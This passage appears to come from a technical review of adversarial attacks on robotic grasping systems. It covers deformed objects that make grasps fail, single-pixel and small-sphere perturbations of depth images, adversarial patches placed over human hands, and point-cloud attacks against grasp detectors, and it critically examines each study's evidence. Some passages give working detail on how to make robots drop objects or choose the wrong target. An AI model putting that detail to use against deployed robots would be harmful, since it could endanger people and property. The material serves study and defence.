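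Lift capability uses the same ratio of wrench to finger force as the Ferrari-Canny formula, but for gravity alone.

The stability score has known weaknesses. It adds forces to torques, which have different units, and Ferrari and Canny call the conversion factor "somehow arbitrary". Roa and Suárez, in *Grasp quality measures*, note that the score also depends on the reference point for torque. The centre of mass is the natural choice, but its location is often unknown to the robot. In three dimensions, two hard fingertips always score zero because they can't resist a twist around the line between them, so the team models soft fingertips.

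### Bending the object with a cage

The full method looks for the shape $O'$ that minimises a weighted sum:

$$O' = \arg\min_{O}\; LC + \lambda_1\, GS + \lambda_2\, \text{Lap}(O).$$

The last term keeps the surface smooth. It averages the vectors from each vertex to its neighbours and squares the length of the result, so a vertex in the middle of an evenly meshed flat area adds nothing and a spike adds a lot. The weights are $\lambda_1 = 10{,}000$ and $\lambda_2 = 50$.

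This penalty replaces the fixed allowance $\epsilon$ in the Berkeley problem. It measures roughness rather than distance from the original, so a broad, gentle bulge adds little to the penalty at each vertex even if it moves the surface a long way. The team measured the distances separately and describes the changes as minimal.

The program deforms the object by moving a grid of control points on the faces of a box around it, rather than moving the vertices one by one. Each point on the object's surface follows a weighted average of the control points, so moving one control point smoothly shifts the nearby surface. The grid spacing starts at 4 cm, if the paper's figure of 0.04 is in metres.

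Simulated annealing then searches for the best positions of the control points. The program nudges them at random, on a scale of 5% of the grid spacing, and recomputes the sum. In the standard version of the algorithm, it keeps every change that lowers the sum and keeps one that raises it by $\Delta$ with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$. The "temperature" $T$ starts at 1,000 and falls by 2% per step, reaching 0.00001 after about 910 steps. The program therefore accepts almost any change early on, which helps it escape shapes that no small change would improve, and accepts only improvements by the end.

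The program runs five such cycles, halving the grid spacing between them. The first cycle can therefore move most of the object, and the last adjusts details a few millimetres across, such as the slope of the surface under a fingertip.

### Twenty objects and three measures

To test the method, the team built AdvGrasp-20, a benchmark of 20 objects from the large grasping dataset GraspNet-1Billion, including a cracker box, a banana, a bowl and a toy camel. For each object, the team generated ten grasps for a two-finger gripper, five with the mechanical planner from Dex-Net 2.0 and five with the neural network GraspNet. The team added five grasps for a three-finger gripper from another network. It then tried each grasp on the original object in the physics simulator PyBullet and kept only those that lifted the object.

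A grasp fails in these tests if the object slips by more than 2 cm or turns by more than 10°. The benchmark has three measures:

- The minimal grasp force is the weakest squeeze that still lifts a 1 kg object. The simulator starts at 50 newtons and reduces the force in steps of 0.2.
- The maximal lifting mass is the heaviest object the gripper can lift when each finger presses with up to 50 newtons.
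- The maximal external disturbance is the strongest push that the grasp withstands in all of 50 directions while holding 1 kg. Each push lasts only 0.008 seconds, so it is more like a tap than a steady pull.

The first measure is easy to check with the earlier formula for the heaviest mass a two-finger grip can lift. At a friction coefficient of 0.6, holding 1 kg between vertical faces takes a force from each finger of at least

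$$\frac{mg}{2\mu} = \frac{9.81}{2 \times 0.6} \approx 8.2\ \text{N}.$$

The lowest values for the original objects are 8.3 newtons for the strawberry and 8.5 for an object labelled "wash soup", so the best grasps in the benchmark come close to the physical limit. One deformed object, the racquetball, falls below that limit and needs only 7.4 newtons after an attack on lift capability alone. This is possible if the fingers close slightly below the ball's equator, where they also push upwards. By the same friction formula, about 4° below would be enough.

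### Some objects became easier to lift

The table gives two-finger results for five objects before and after the combined attack, and averages over all 20. The listed values must be averages over several grasps, because many are not multiples of the simulator's step.

| Object | Minimal force for 1 kg (N) | Maximal mass (kg) | Maximal push (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberry | 8.3 → 33.2 | 4.3 → 4.1 | 41 → 31 |
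| Tomato soup can | 16.2 → 32.0 | 3.7 → 3.3 | 33 → 24 |
| Mouse | 20.7 → 25.4 | 3.6 → 1.9 | 25 → 1 |
| Toy airplane | 29.2 → 14.6 | 3.6 → 1.8 | 27 → 16 |
| Camel | 15.5 → 9.7 | 4.0 → 3.9 | 37 → 40 |
| Average of 20 | 19.8 → 26.1 | 3.6 → 3.1 | 32.8 → 21.6 |

The attack raised the required force for 14 objects and lowered it for 6. The force quadrupled for the strawberry and doubled for the soup can, but it halved for the toy airplane and fell by about a third for the camel. The other two measures worsened more consistently, each for 16 objects. Three-finger grasps lost more of their lifting ability than two-finger grasps. The average force that three-finger grasps needed rose from 11.8 to 19.9 newtons, and the average mass they could lift fell from 5.8 to 3.1 kg.

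The search lowered the values of two formulas without running the simulator's lifting test, which partly explains the failures. Their values can fall even when the simulated grasp gets better. An attack on lift capability alone did raise the camel's required force, from 15.5 to 19.8 newtons, so the combined objective may have misdirected the search in that case. For the toy airplane, even the lift-only attack cut the required force to 11.9 newtons, so the formula did not match the simulator's result.

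The measures are also inconsistent. In a grasp that depends on friction, the required force is proportional to the mass. A deformed strawberry that needs 33.2 newtons for 1 kg should therefore slip at about 1.5 kg when the fingers press with 50 newtons, but the listed figure is 4.1 kg. Averaging over several grasps can explain some but not all of this gap. The fourfold increase is therefore weak evidence that the deformed strawberry is four times harder to hold.

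It is also unclear how much the optimisation contributed. *AdvGrasp* keeps only grasps that succeeded on the original shape, so even a random deformation would probably make them worse on average. It compares its combined attack with versions that target only lift or only stability, but not with random deformations of the same size. The three versions have similar effects on two-finger grasps. After the lift-only, stability-only and combined attacks, the average force needed for 1 kg is 27.3, 25.6 and 26.1 newtons respectively, and the average push that the grasps withstand is 24.9, 22.0 and 21.6 newtons. If the target makes so little difference, much of the damage may come from changing the shape at all.

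Every object in the force test also weighs 1 kg, including the strawberry, though real objects would be much lighter. Scaled to a realistic 20 g, the strawberry would need 0.17 newtons before the attack and 0.66 after it, and any gripper that can hold a soup can will manage both. A full soup can of about 350 g would need 6 newtons before the attack and 11 after it.

### Two printed objects

The team tried the method on a real arm with two of the objects, the tomato soup can and a container of Dabao SOD skin cream. For each object, they chose one grasp and 3D-printed the original and deformed versions. The prints were too light, so the team hollowed them out, split them in half and put lead balls inside to bring each to 1 kg. A Robotiq two-finger gripper then carried out the chosen grasp.

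With a maximum force of 30 newtons, the gripper lifted the original cream container, but the deformed one slipped and fell. At 20 newtons it lifted the original soup can and dropped the deformed one. The paper doesn't report how many times the team repeated these attempts.

Both forces lie between the simulated averages before and after the attack, which are 27.9 and 32.8 newtons for the container and 16.2 and 32.0 newtons for the can, so the real results agree with the simulation. The results also depend on the force chosen, because the same averages imply that a gripper pressing with 40 newtons should lift all four objects.

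The mass and centre of mass of a 3D-printed soup can depend on what the experimenter puts inside. For example, if the plastic weighed 150 g and the lead filling 850 g, placing the lead 5 mm further to one side in one version than in the other would move the centre of mass by about 4 mm. The attack works partly through such slight shifts, so careless filling of the can could mimic or cancel its effect. The paper reports the total mass but no measured centre of mass for either version.

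Surface friction can change too. *Comprehensive Sliding Wear Analysis of 3D-Printed ABS, PLA, and HIPS* (2025) cites friction coefficients between 0.37 and 0.75 for printed parts made of PLA, a common printing plastic, depending on how densely the printer fills the part and how long it has soaked in water. These figures come from wear tests, not tests with rubber gripper pads. If a gripper met the same range, the minimum force needed to hold 1 kg would vary from 6.5 to 13.3 newtons with no change of shape. This relative difference is larger than the attack's average effect on two-finger grasps.

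Friction can vary across a single print. A printer builds a sloping surface as a staircase of thin layers, and *The Influence of Model Orientation on the Surface Roughness of Polymeric Models* (2025) identifies these steps as one reason roughness depends on which way up the part was printed. *Optimization of 3D Printing Parameters for Enhanced Surface Quality and Wear Resistance* (2023) describes a study in which friction was higher across a printed sample than along it. An attack that tilts the surface under a fingertip also changes the steps there. To isolate the effect of shape, an experimenter should print both versions with the same settings and orientation, and could cover the contact areas with the same tape.

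### Why a scoring network missed the bad grasps

The team also tested whether a neural network could detect the bad grasps. It used PointNetGPD (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2018), which judges a grasp from the part of a point cloud that lies between the gripper's fingers. Its two-class version labels each grasp good or bad. The team compared these labels with simulated outcomes, counting a grasp as bad if the object ended up more than 3 cm or 10° from its intended pose. Most of the grasps on deformed objects were bad in simulation, and PointNetGPD failed to flag most of these.

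PointNetGPD never receives the information it would need to predict these failures. The points between the fingers show the object's local shape but not its weight or centre of mass, which help determine whether it slips in the simulation. The training labels don't account for these properties either. Liang and colleagues counted a grasp as good, roughly, if it was antipodal at a friction coefficient below 0.6. A grasp on a deformed object can pass that test and still fail because the object is heavy and hangs to one side.

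More training on the same kind of input would not fix this. A robot could instead weigh the object at the start of the lift, or feel it turning between the fingers, and then grip harder or try again closer to the centre of mass.

Mechanical scores are also imperfect predictors of what happens on a real robot. *Predicting grasp success in the real world* (Rubert et al., 2019), which examined seven common scores, notes that earlier studies had found such limits.

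### What happens if the robot chooses again

The method's main limitation is that it fixes the grasp in advance. The simulator applies the original contact points to the deformed shape, whereas a planner with a camera would see the deformed object and might choose a different grasp. *AdvGrasp* describes the deformations as concentrated near the contact points. On a soup can, that leaves most of the wall roughly as it was, so a gripper turned 90° around the can would probably find two good surfaces. The shifted centre of mass would also affect the new grasp, but a planner could compensate by gripping a little higher or lower.

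The benchmark doesn't rerun the Dex-Net planner or GraspNet on each deformed object to find and test a new first-choice grasp. Its results therefore show that particular grasps became worse, but not whether the objects became hard to grasp.

A factory robot may match the camera's view to a stored 3D model and reuse a grasp computed earlier for that model. If the software matches the deformed object to the original's model, the robot will use the grasp that the deformation was designed to defeat. The attacker would need to know which grasp that is and have a way to swap the object.

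The paper argues for attacking the physics because fooling a network doesn't necessarily make a robot drop anything. Some grasping systems have no scoring network to fool. In those that do, the scores can be unreliable even without an attack. The paper shows one grasp that failed despite a high GraspNet score and another that succeeded despite a low one. An attack that only lowers such scores may leave the actual grasp as firm as before. A mechanical attack avoids this problem, since a grasp that can't support the object will fail whichever program proposed it.

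A robot usually chooses its grasp using some score, so an attacker who changes only the mechanics of one grasp has no influence over whether the robot picks it. Changing only the scores may lead the robot to another grasp that works. A search can account for both the robot's choice and the mechanics by running the whole planner on every candidate shape. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this with Contact-GraspNet, which planned new grasps from each deformed object's point cloud. Even with this replanning, success on a printed mustard bottle fell from 80% to 30% over 20 trials per version.

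## Depth and colour changes that mislead grasp-scoring networks

An attacker can also leave the object alone and change the scores that a network gives to possible grasps. The object stays as easy to hold, so any extra failures must come from the robot's choice of grasp. Naif Alharthi and Martim Brandão explored this in *Physical and Digital Adversarial Attacks on Grasp Quality Networks* (2024). Their digital attack changes a single pixel of the depth image, and their physical attack adds a barely visible sphere to the scene. King's College London's *Cybersecurity* page lists the study next to a related one on physical attacks against motion planners, the programs that plan the arm's path.

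According to *AdvGrasp*, the attacks adapted methods from image classification and lowered the networks' predicted grasp quality, but did not directly address the physical side of grasping. A lower prediction does not necessarily mean that the robot will drop the object.

### One pixel, or one small ball

A single wrong pixel seems too small to matter, especially since GQ-CNN shrinks each crop to 32 by 32 pixels, which dilutes the error. If the crop starts out 96 pixels wide and the program averages each block of nine pixels into one, a 9 cm error in one pixel becomes a 1 cm error in one pixel of the smaller image.

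That is still about twice the typical depth error in GQ-CNN's training images, and it forms an isolated spike with a depth edge on every side. Mahler and colleagues chose convolutional layers, which respond to small local patterns, partly because earlier research had found depth edges useful for learning to grasp.

The spike can also add candidate grasps, because the Dex-Net planner draws them from pairs of edge pixels. A false edge may therefore produce grasps that no real surface supports. The planner also centres and rotates a separate crop for each grasp, so the bad pixel appears in a different place in each nearby crop and falls outside the crops of distant grasps. It could lower one grasp's score and raise its neighbour's.

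An attacker has to choose only the pixel's row, column and false depth, or a ball's size and position on the table. With so few unknowns, trial and error can work without access to the network's parameters, as long as the attacker can see the scores.

A 3-by-3 median filter should stop the one-pixel attack. It replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, and one extreme value among nine can't be the middle one. The filter only helps if it runs after the attacker's change.

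A ball is harder to filter out. A 5 mm ball appears about four pixels wide to a camera with a focal length of 600 pixels looking down from 70 cm. It rises 5 mm above the table, roughly the size of the depth errors in GQ-CNN's training, so a real sensor might also fail to distinguish it from noise.

Unlike the pixel, the ball is a physical object, so a finger coming down beside the target object could hit the ball. GQ-CNN's training labels count such a collision as a failure, so part of any fall in score could be correct. An experimenter would need to compare the optimised ball position with other positions equally close to the target object.

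### Painting over a hand in software

Changing grasp scores can also protect people. Networks that can grasp unfamiliar objects may give high scores to a person's hand, or to an object so close to the hand that the opening gripper would hit it. In *Quality-focused Active Adversarial Policy for Safe Grasping in Human-Robot Interaction*, Li, Beuran and Chong (2025) present QFAAP, a method that uses an adversarial pattern to steer the robot towards other objects.

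Li and colleagues rely on an effect that they credit to *Shortcut-enhanced Multimodal Backdoor Attack in Vision-guided Robot Grasping*, an earlier study by Li, Gao and Chong. When a high-scoring object comes within about 0.5 to 1 cm of a lower-scoring one, the lower score falls further, and it may drop to zero on contact. The earlier study used score changes to do harm, through a backdoor (a hidden response to a trigger) that makes the robot grasp objects in the wrong order.

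QFAAP makes the hand the high-scoring object. One program finds the hand in each colour frame, and another paints the pattern over it. The grasping network then scores the altered frame, where the pattern should lower the scores of objects beside the hand. The software sets every score on the hand to zero, and the robot takes the best remaining grasp. Without the zeroing, the pattern would tend to attract the gripper to the hand.

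Li and colleagues optimise the pattern by pasting it onto training images at random sizes and positions, with the network's parameters fixed. If $Q_{\text{in}}$ stands for the scores on the patch and $Q_{\text{out}}$ for the scores elsewhere in the image, the program minimises

$$L = -\text{mean}(Q_{\text{in}}) + 0.1\,\text{var}(Q_{\text{in}}) + 0.5\,|\min Q_{\text{in}} - \max Q_{\text{out}}| + 0.1\,L_{\text{tv}},$$

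averaged over a batch of images. The first term raises the patch's scores and the second evens them out. $L_{\text{tv}}$ keeps the pattern smooth.

The third term is the absolute difference between the lowest score on the patch and the highest score outside it. If these are 0.3 and 0.9, the program can reduce the difference by raising the first or lowering the second, so the term rewards suppressing other objects. Once the two scores are equal, that reward disappears and the term penalises any further lead for the patch.

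A square pattern cut to the outline of a hand loses some of its parts, so a second stage adjusts it in every frame. This projected gradient step takes the mean score on the hand, $\text{mean}(Q_h)$, and computes how it changes with each pixel:

$$x \leftarrow \Pi_{\epsilon}\big[x + \delta\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x\, \text{mean}(Q_h))\big].$$

Every pixel on the hand moves by $\delta$ in the direction that raises the score, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ clips the total change to at most $\epsilon = 8/255$. With $\delta = 0.008$, or about 2/255, a pixel can reach the limit in four steps. (The published formula has $\delta$ inside the sign function, where its size would make no difference.)

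### High scores on datasets, fewer collisions on an arm

The dataset tests measure the share of the patch's pixels that score above 0.5. Li and colleagues optimised patches against six networks that score every pixel, including GG-CNN and Kumra and colleagues' GR-ConvNet. On Cornell, a dataset of single objects, the share ranged from 27% for TF-Grasp to 99.4% for GG-CNN. For all six networks, it was at least 90% on OCID, which shows cluttered scenes, and between 51% and 82% on Jacquard, a large simulated dataset. The per-frame adjustment raised every share, by 0.1 to 5.8 percentage points.

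Patches optimised on the cluttered scenes transferred best to other datasets, where 71% to 99% of their pixels scored above 0.5. For one patch optimised on Cornell, that share fell from 71% to 22% when Li and colleagues tested it on OCID.

These figures show that the networks score the pattern itself as graspable, but they don't measure how much the neighbouring objects' scores fall. They also include no random pattern for comparison. GG-CNN found a correct grasp in only 18.6% of the OCID images, yet it gave high scores to 96.9% of the patch there, so it may simply give high scores to many regions.

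The tests on a real arm are more informative. A camera on the arm pointed down at objects that the network had not been trained on. A hand moved to within 0.5 cm of the highest-scoring object without touching it and stayed still. Li and colleagues counted how often the network's highest-scoring grasp was away from both the hand and the object beside it, and how often the robot hit the hand.

| Method | Safe first choice, two objects | Hit the hand, 10 objects | Hit the hand, 30 objects |
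|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified network | 13% | 62% | not tested |
| Scores on the hand set to zero | 15% | 58% | not tested |
| Zeroed area 10 pixels wider | 40% | not tested | 50.7% |
| Scores fade out over 15 pixels | 58% | not tested | 36.7% |
| QFAAP | 88–89% | 16% | 13.3% |

The first two columns of results come from 100 trials per method and the last from 150. QFAAP's lead is far too large to be due to chance. Zeroing the hand alone hardly helped because the robot still reached for the object next to the hand.

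The effect weakens quickly with distance. In 195 trials at each distance, the first choice was safe 93.3% of the time when the hand touched the object, 81.0% at 0.5 cm, 47.6% at 1 cm and 17.4% at 2 cm. Depending on the gripper, a 2 cm gap may be too narrow for an opening finger, so the method could fail to prevent some dangerous grasps.

It is less clear how much the per-frame adjustment helped. Collisions fell from 20 to 12 in 100 grasps with the adjustment, but that difference could easily be due to chance. In a separate test, the hand approached while the arm was moving, withdrew and approached again. The robot turned away, went back to its target and turned away again in 84.0% of 150 attempts with the adjustment and 74.7% without it.

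Even in this deliberately difficult setting, hitting a hand in about one attempt out of seven is a poor result for a safety system. Still, five robotics researchers who tried the system felt much safer with it, rating their sense of safety 4.8 out of 5, compared with 1.6 without it.

Two comparisons are missing. The first is a plain or random pattern on the hand, which would show how much the optimisation adds to simply covering the hand. The second is an ordinary collision check. A program given the hand's position could calculate the space that the open gripper needs and reject any grasp where that space overlaps the hand, much as Dex-Net rejects grasps that would hit the table. This check would work at 2 cm as well as at 0.5 cm, and it wouldn't depend on a quirk of the network that better training might remove.

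The arm and the hand were real, but the attack was digital. Li and colleagues never printed the pattern and left out the extra image variations that printing usually requires. The attack would be much harder to carry out by wearing a glove with the same design.

### When the network also reads depth

QFAAP changes only colours, and many grasping networks also take a depth image. If $g_c$ and $g_d$ describe how strongly a score responds to small changes in colour and depth, then changes $\delta_c$ and $\delta_d$ shift it by approximately

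$$\Delta Q \approx g_c \cdot \delta_c + g_d \cdot \delta_d.$$

A colour pattern leaves $\delta_d$ at zero. The depth image still shows an ordinary hand, however strange the hand looks in colour, so the score from a network that relies mainly on depth is unlikely to change much.

Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Adversarial Quality Policy for Safe Grasping*, argue that grasping networks are more sensitive to depth than to colour because they depend on the geometry of objects. Their method, MAQP, therefore places one patch in the colour image and another at the same position in the depth image, and optimises the two jointly, using the same loss as QFAAP.

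The experiments don't include a colour-only patch on the same networks, so the size of the weakness is unknown, and it may vary a great deal. In object recognition, attackers have changed only the colour and still defeated networks that read both colour and depth.

The table roughly compares the two studies. It gives the share of patch pixels that score above 0.5, after the per-frame adjustment, for colour-only networks under QFAAP and colour-and-depth networks under MAQP.

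| Network | Cornell, colour | Cornell, colour and depth | OCID, colour | OCID, colour and depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GG-CNN | 99.5% | 70.1% | 97.6% | 85.7% |
| GG-CNN2 | 72.3% | 90.3% | 93.0% | 97.6% |
| GR-ConvNet | 94.9% | 85.9% | 94.9% | 87.0% |
| FCG-Net | 97.6% | 89.5% | 92.4% | 92.5% |
| SE-ResUNet | 91.4% | 97.2% | 98.7% | 90.1% |

Adding depth as a second input lowered the figure in six of ten cases, even though the attack could then change the depth image too. Because the teams trained separate networks for each study, this is only weak evidence that the second input makes these networks somewhat harder to manipulate.

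MAQP initialises the colour patch with values from a uniform distribution and the depth patch with values from a normal distribution centred on zero, to match how the software centres real depth images. The program then clips the depth patch to values between 0 and 1, which sets about half of its pixels to zero at the start.

The second adjustment balances the depth and colour inputs during the per-frame step. Xie and colleagues divide the strength of the depth gradient by that of the colour gradient, then multiply the colour gradient by the resulting ratio $\rho$. They report ratios between 0.99 and 1.03 and take these as evidence that the balancing works, but they don't report the ratios before balancing, which would have shown whether depth dominates. If the step still uses only the gradient's sign, as in QFAAP, the multiplication has no effect, because a positive factor doesn't change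 the sign.

The third allows larger depth changes at points farther from the camera, where depth sensors are noisier. If $s$ is a point's distance from the camera, rescaled so that the nearest point in the image is 0 and the farthest is 1, the limit at that point is $(1 + \lambda s)\,\epsilon$, where $\lambda$ sets how fast the limit grows with distance. A hand above a table is usually among the closest things to the camera, so its limit would stay near the original $\epsilon$.

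Each adjustment improved the figure for two of the three networks and lowered it for the third, with changes of one to four percentage points. For the distance-dependent limit, it is unclear which network got worse, because the paper lists 85.9% for GR-ConvNet and 89.5% for FCG-Net in one table and swaps the two values in another.

The real robot arm avoided a moving hand in 23 of 25 attempts with the per-frame adjustment and 21 of 25 without it. A difference of two attempts is very weak evidence of the adjustment's effect. Both versions used colour and depth patches, so the trial doesn't show what the depth patch added.

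An attacker could not print the depth patch, because ink changes only colour, and false depth requires physical relief or a surface that disturbs the sensor. MAQP avoids this problem because its software edits the colour and depth images after the camera has recorded them.

### Why a lower score need not mean a dropped object

A robot that always carries out its highest-scoring grasp uses the scores only to rank the candidates. Let $G$ be the set of available grasps that would hold the object, $B$ the set that would drop it, and $Q'$ the scores after the attack. The robot picks a bad grasp only if

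$$\max_{u \in B} Q'(u) > \max_{u \in G} Q'(u).$$

Average predicted quality is a poor measure of an attack because the robot executes only the highest-scoring grasp. Suppose the top score is 0.9 among good grasps and 0.5 among bad ones. An attack that halves every score leaves these at 0.45 and 0.25, so the robot makes the same movement as before. Lowering the best grasp to 0.2 achieves little if another good one scores 0.85. But raising a single bad grasp from 0.5 to 0.95 causes a failure while barely changing the average over several hundred candidates.

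The absolute score matters in some systems. A robot that rejects any grasp scoring below 0.5 would stop picking up objects after the attack that halves every score, which could cost a warehouse money even if nothing falls. A robot that chooses between a gripper and a suction cup by comparing their scores might switch tools, though the new tool may work just as well.

In the Dex-Net trials by Mahler and colleagues on eight awkward objects, a random choice among antipodal candidates succeeded 58% of the time, because the candidates had already passed a geometric test. An attack that completely scrambled GQ-CNN's ranking would thus have left the robot succeeding in more than half of its attempts. To do more damage, the attack must move bad grasps up the ranking.

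QFAAP provides direct evidence that large score changes can leave grasp success almost unchanged. With 30 objects on the table, the robot picked up its chosen object in 80.0% of 150 attempts when hands were in view and 81.3% when they were not. The pattern changed which object the robot chose, but the new object was about as easy to hold. Score attacks may therefore be better suited to sending a robot to the wrong object than to making it drop the right one. Choosing the wrong object can still do harm if that object is a hand or someone else's medicine.

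Scores also match outcomes poorly even without an attack, and the datasets' test for a correct grasp adds another mismatch. A predicted grasp counts as correct if it overlaps a labelled rectangle by more than 25% and its angle is within 30° of the label. GR-ConvNet met that standard on 53.7% of the OCID images. Li and colleagues used GR-ConvNet and OCID to optimise the pattern for their arm, which succeeded in about 80% of its grasps. The objects and scenes differed, but part of the gap is probably because the labels don't cover every grasp that would work.

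A decisive test would have to follow the attack through to the lift. For each object and position, the experimenter would use a real depth camera and record the full ranking of grasps with and without the perturbation. If the top-ranked grasp stays the same, the attack has failed, even if the scores changed. If it changes, the robot should carry out both the original and the new top-ranked grasp several times with the perturbation in place.

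If the grasp chosen before the perturbation still holds in the perturbed scene, but the one chosen afterwards drops the object, the attack has misled the network. If both grasps hold, the score change was harmless. If both fail although the original grasp worked in the clean scene, the perturbation has probably physically interfered, as a ball under a fingertip might. Repeating the trials with a randomly placed ball, or a random pixel change of the same size, would show whether optimising the perturbation mattered.

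Such a test needs more trials than many robot experiments include. Detecting a fall in success from 90% to 75% with reasonable confidence takes about 100 grasps in each condition. With 25 per condition, as in the MAQP trial, an experimenter would usually miss a real fall of that size.

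## Point-cloud perturbations against six-degree-of-freedom grasp detectors

The depth patches in MAQP misled networks that plan grasps from directly above. A 6-DoF grasp detector works from a point cloud, with more steps between the depth image and the gripper's movement. Researchers have attacked point-cloud networks since the late 2010s, but mostly those that classify single objects, such as chairs or bottles. No published experiment appears to have optimised small point shifts against a 6-DoF detector and then counted failed grasps on a real robot, so the evidence has to come from work on classifiers, random corruption and materials that depth cameras handle badly.

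### From a point cloud to a ranked list of grasps

AnyGrasp, a detector for two-finger grippers, works in six steps, which Fang, Wang and colleagues describe in *AnyGrasp* (2022):

1. The program divides space into 5 mm cubes and thins the cloud to about one point per cube.
2. A 3D convolutional network predicts, for each point, whether it lies on an object and how likely a grasp there is to work.
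3. From the promising points, the program picks 1,024 widely spread seeds.
4. The network scores 300 approach directions at each seed, and the program selects one.
5. Using the points in a cylinder along that direction, the network predicts a score and a finger width for 60 grasps, which combine 12 rotations with 5 depths.
6. The program lowers the scores of grasps far from the object's estimated centre of mass, keeps the best grasp at each seed and ranks the results.

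The program then checks the top 100 grasps for collisions. It models the gripper as three blocks and rejects any grasp in which a measured point falls inside a block. It also shifts the gripper sideways so that both fingers have the same distance to travel, since a finger that touches first can push the object away. On the researchers' robot, a planner carried out the highest-scoring grasp within 25° of vertical.

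*Robust Loss Functions for Object Grasping under Limited Ground Truth* (2024) describes the baseline network for the GraspNet-1Billion dataset as having three parts. ApproachNet proposes approach directions, OperationNet generates grasps from them, and ToleranceNet rates how robust the grasps are. In Contact-GraspNet, an error in the predicted contact point moves the whole gripper.

### Where false points can do damage

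An attacker can move, remove or add points, or change a whole block of them by inserting a false depth region. Moving points alters the apparent shape around a seed. Thinning the cloud on a grid of 5 mm cubes may hide part of a small change, because a 1 mm shift along one axis moves only about a fifth of the points into a different cube.

Added points can affect AnyGrasp in ways that have no equivalent in classification. A few false points where a finger would go make the collision check reject a good grasp, even if the network scored it highly. Removing real points beside an object may make the check pass a grasp that hits something. If the network takes an isolated false point for part of an object, that point is also likely to become a seed, because the sampling step favours points far from the others.

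The centring step is less sensitive to false points. Suppose the gripper opens to 85 mm around a 40 mm box, and a false point appears 10 mm outside one face. The program moves the gripper 5 mm towards that side, and both fingers still clear the box easily.

### Attacks built for classifiers

Much of the early work targeted PointNet, a classifier that processes each point separately and then combines the results:

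$$f(X) = \gamma\big(\max_{x_i \in X} h(x_i)\big).$$

Here $h$ turns each point into a list of features, the maximum keeps the largest value of each feature across all points, and $\gamma$ converts those values into class probabilities. Only the points that supply at least one of those largest values, called "critical" points, affect the output.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Point Sets*, tested three attacks. The first repeatedly shifts all the points in the direction that lowers the probability $f_y$ of the correct class:

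$$X \leftarrow X - \alpha\,\frac{\nabla_X f_y(X)}{\|\nabla_X f_y(X)\|_2}.$$

Point detachment removes the points that matter most. If $H_{ij}$ is the value of feature $j$ at point $i$, and $\Delta_j$ is the gap between the largest and second-largest values of that feature, the importance of point $i$ is roughly

$$I_i = \sum_j \frac{\partial f_y}{\partial H_{ij}}\,\Delta_j.$$

The program removes the most important point, recalculates and repeats. Point attachment keeps the original points unchanged and searches for extra points $X'$ that minimise $f_y(X \cup X') + \lambda D_C(X, X')$, where $D_C$ is the average distance from each new point to its nearest original point.

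| Attack on PointNet, 1,024 points per object | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 89.2% |
| Shift all points, average distance 0.02 | 59.2% |
| Shift all points, average distance 0.06 | 0% |
| Remove 40 points | 78.9% |
| Remove 200 points | 67.6% |
| Add 100 points | 75.1–80.3% |

If the objects have a radius of 1, as is usual for this dataset, a distance of 0.06 corresponds to 6 mm on an object with a radius of 10 cm. PointNet withstood the random removal of up to 200 points, so it mattered which points were removed.

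These attacks need the victim's parameters. To fool other networks too, Hamdi, Rojas and colleagues (2019), in *AdvPC*, added an auto-encoder $G$, a network that compresses a point cloud and rebuilds a natural-looking version of it. Their attack must fool the classifier $F$ both before and after this reconstruction:

$$\min_{\delta}\; (1-\gamma)\,L\big(F(X+\delta)\big) + \gamma\,L\big(F(G(X+\delta))\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

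The loss $L$ falls as the classifier moves towards a wrong label, and $\gamma = 0.25$ sets the weight of the second term. On average across pairs of networks, 24.9% of the altered clouds fooled a network that the attack had not used, compared with 11.5% and 8.9% for two earlier methods.

Zhang and colleagues achieved much stronger transfer by adding momentum, which accumulates the gradient over successive steps. Clouds optimised against PointNet then cut the accuracy of its successor, PointNet++, from 80.3% to 5.5%. Hamdi and colleagues didn't compare AdvPC with this method, and the two teams limited the shifts differently, so it is unclear which method transfers better.

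### What carries over to grasping

An attacker who has a detector's parameters can still compute gradients and shift the points, but needs a new objective. *Graspness Discovery in Clutters for Fast and Accurate Grasp Detection* (2024) gives the training loss of GSNet, the network on which AnyGrasp builds:

$$L = L_o + \alpha(L_p + \lambda L_v) + \beta(L_s + L_w).$$

The terms measure errors in finding objects, graspable points, approach directions, grasp scores and finger widths. Raising their total would make many predictions worse but would not necessarily move a bad grasp to the top of the ranking.

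With 1,024 seeds, lowering one grasp's score may just promote a nearly identical grasp a few millimetres away. Several steps, including seed selection and the collision check, are discrete and give the attacker no useful gradient. Liu and Hu (2025) argue more generally in *Seeing is Not Believing* that attacks on simple 3D classifiers don't work when applied directly to systems that process whole scenes.

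The detachment formula depends on a single maximum over the whole object, but a detector may take such maxima only over small neighbourhoods. *MMGNet* (Cao, Pan and colleagues, 2026), for example, takes them over 32 points near each seed, so the formula could at best identify points that matter locally. AdvPC's loss would need an auto-encoder trained on cluttered scenes captured from one side, though a network that repairs depth images might replace the auto-encoder.

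A wrong class label is always an error, whereas a slightly wrong gripper pose may not matter. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *GraspNet*, an early description of the GraspNet dataset, give each grasp a score of

$$s = 1.1 - \mu,$$

where $\mu$ is the lowest friction coefficient, in steps of 0.1, at which the grasp is antipodal. A gripper that squeezes a box squarely scores 1.0. If an attack turns it by 10°, the grasp needs the same friction as the shallowest slope on the Berkeley cube and still scores 0.9. A 30° turn lowers the score to 0.5. In the GraspNet team's trials on ten objects, grasps with a score of 1.0 succeeded 96% of the time on average, those with 0.5 succeeded 63% of the time, and those with 0.1 only 14%.

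The effect of a position error depends on the clearance between the gripper and the object. An 85 mm gripper around an 80 mm box has 2.5 mm to spare on each side, so a 3 mm error brings a finger down on top of the box. The same error has no effect around a 40 mm box. The average movement of the predicted poses is therefore a poor measure of an attack's effect, because a small movement can make one grasp fail while a larger one leaves another unaffected.

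### Turning point shifts into a surface

The classifier attacks treat every point as free to move in three dimensions. A depth camera measures one distance $z$ per pixel, and the program computes the point as

$$p = z\,K^{-1}(u, v, 1)^\top,$$

where $(u,v)$ is the pixel and $K$ describes the lens. A false depth reading can therefore only slide a point along its line of sight. To produce the reading physically, the attacker has to build a surface that crosses each line at the right distance, without anything in front of it.

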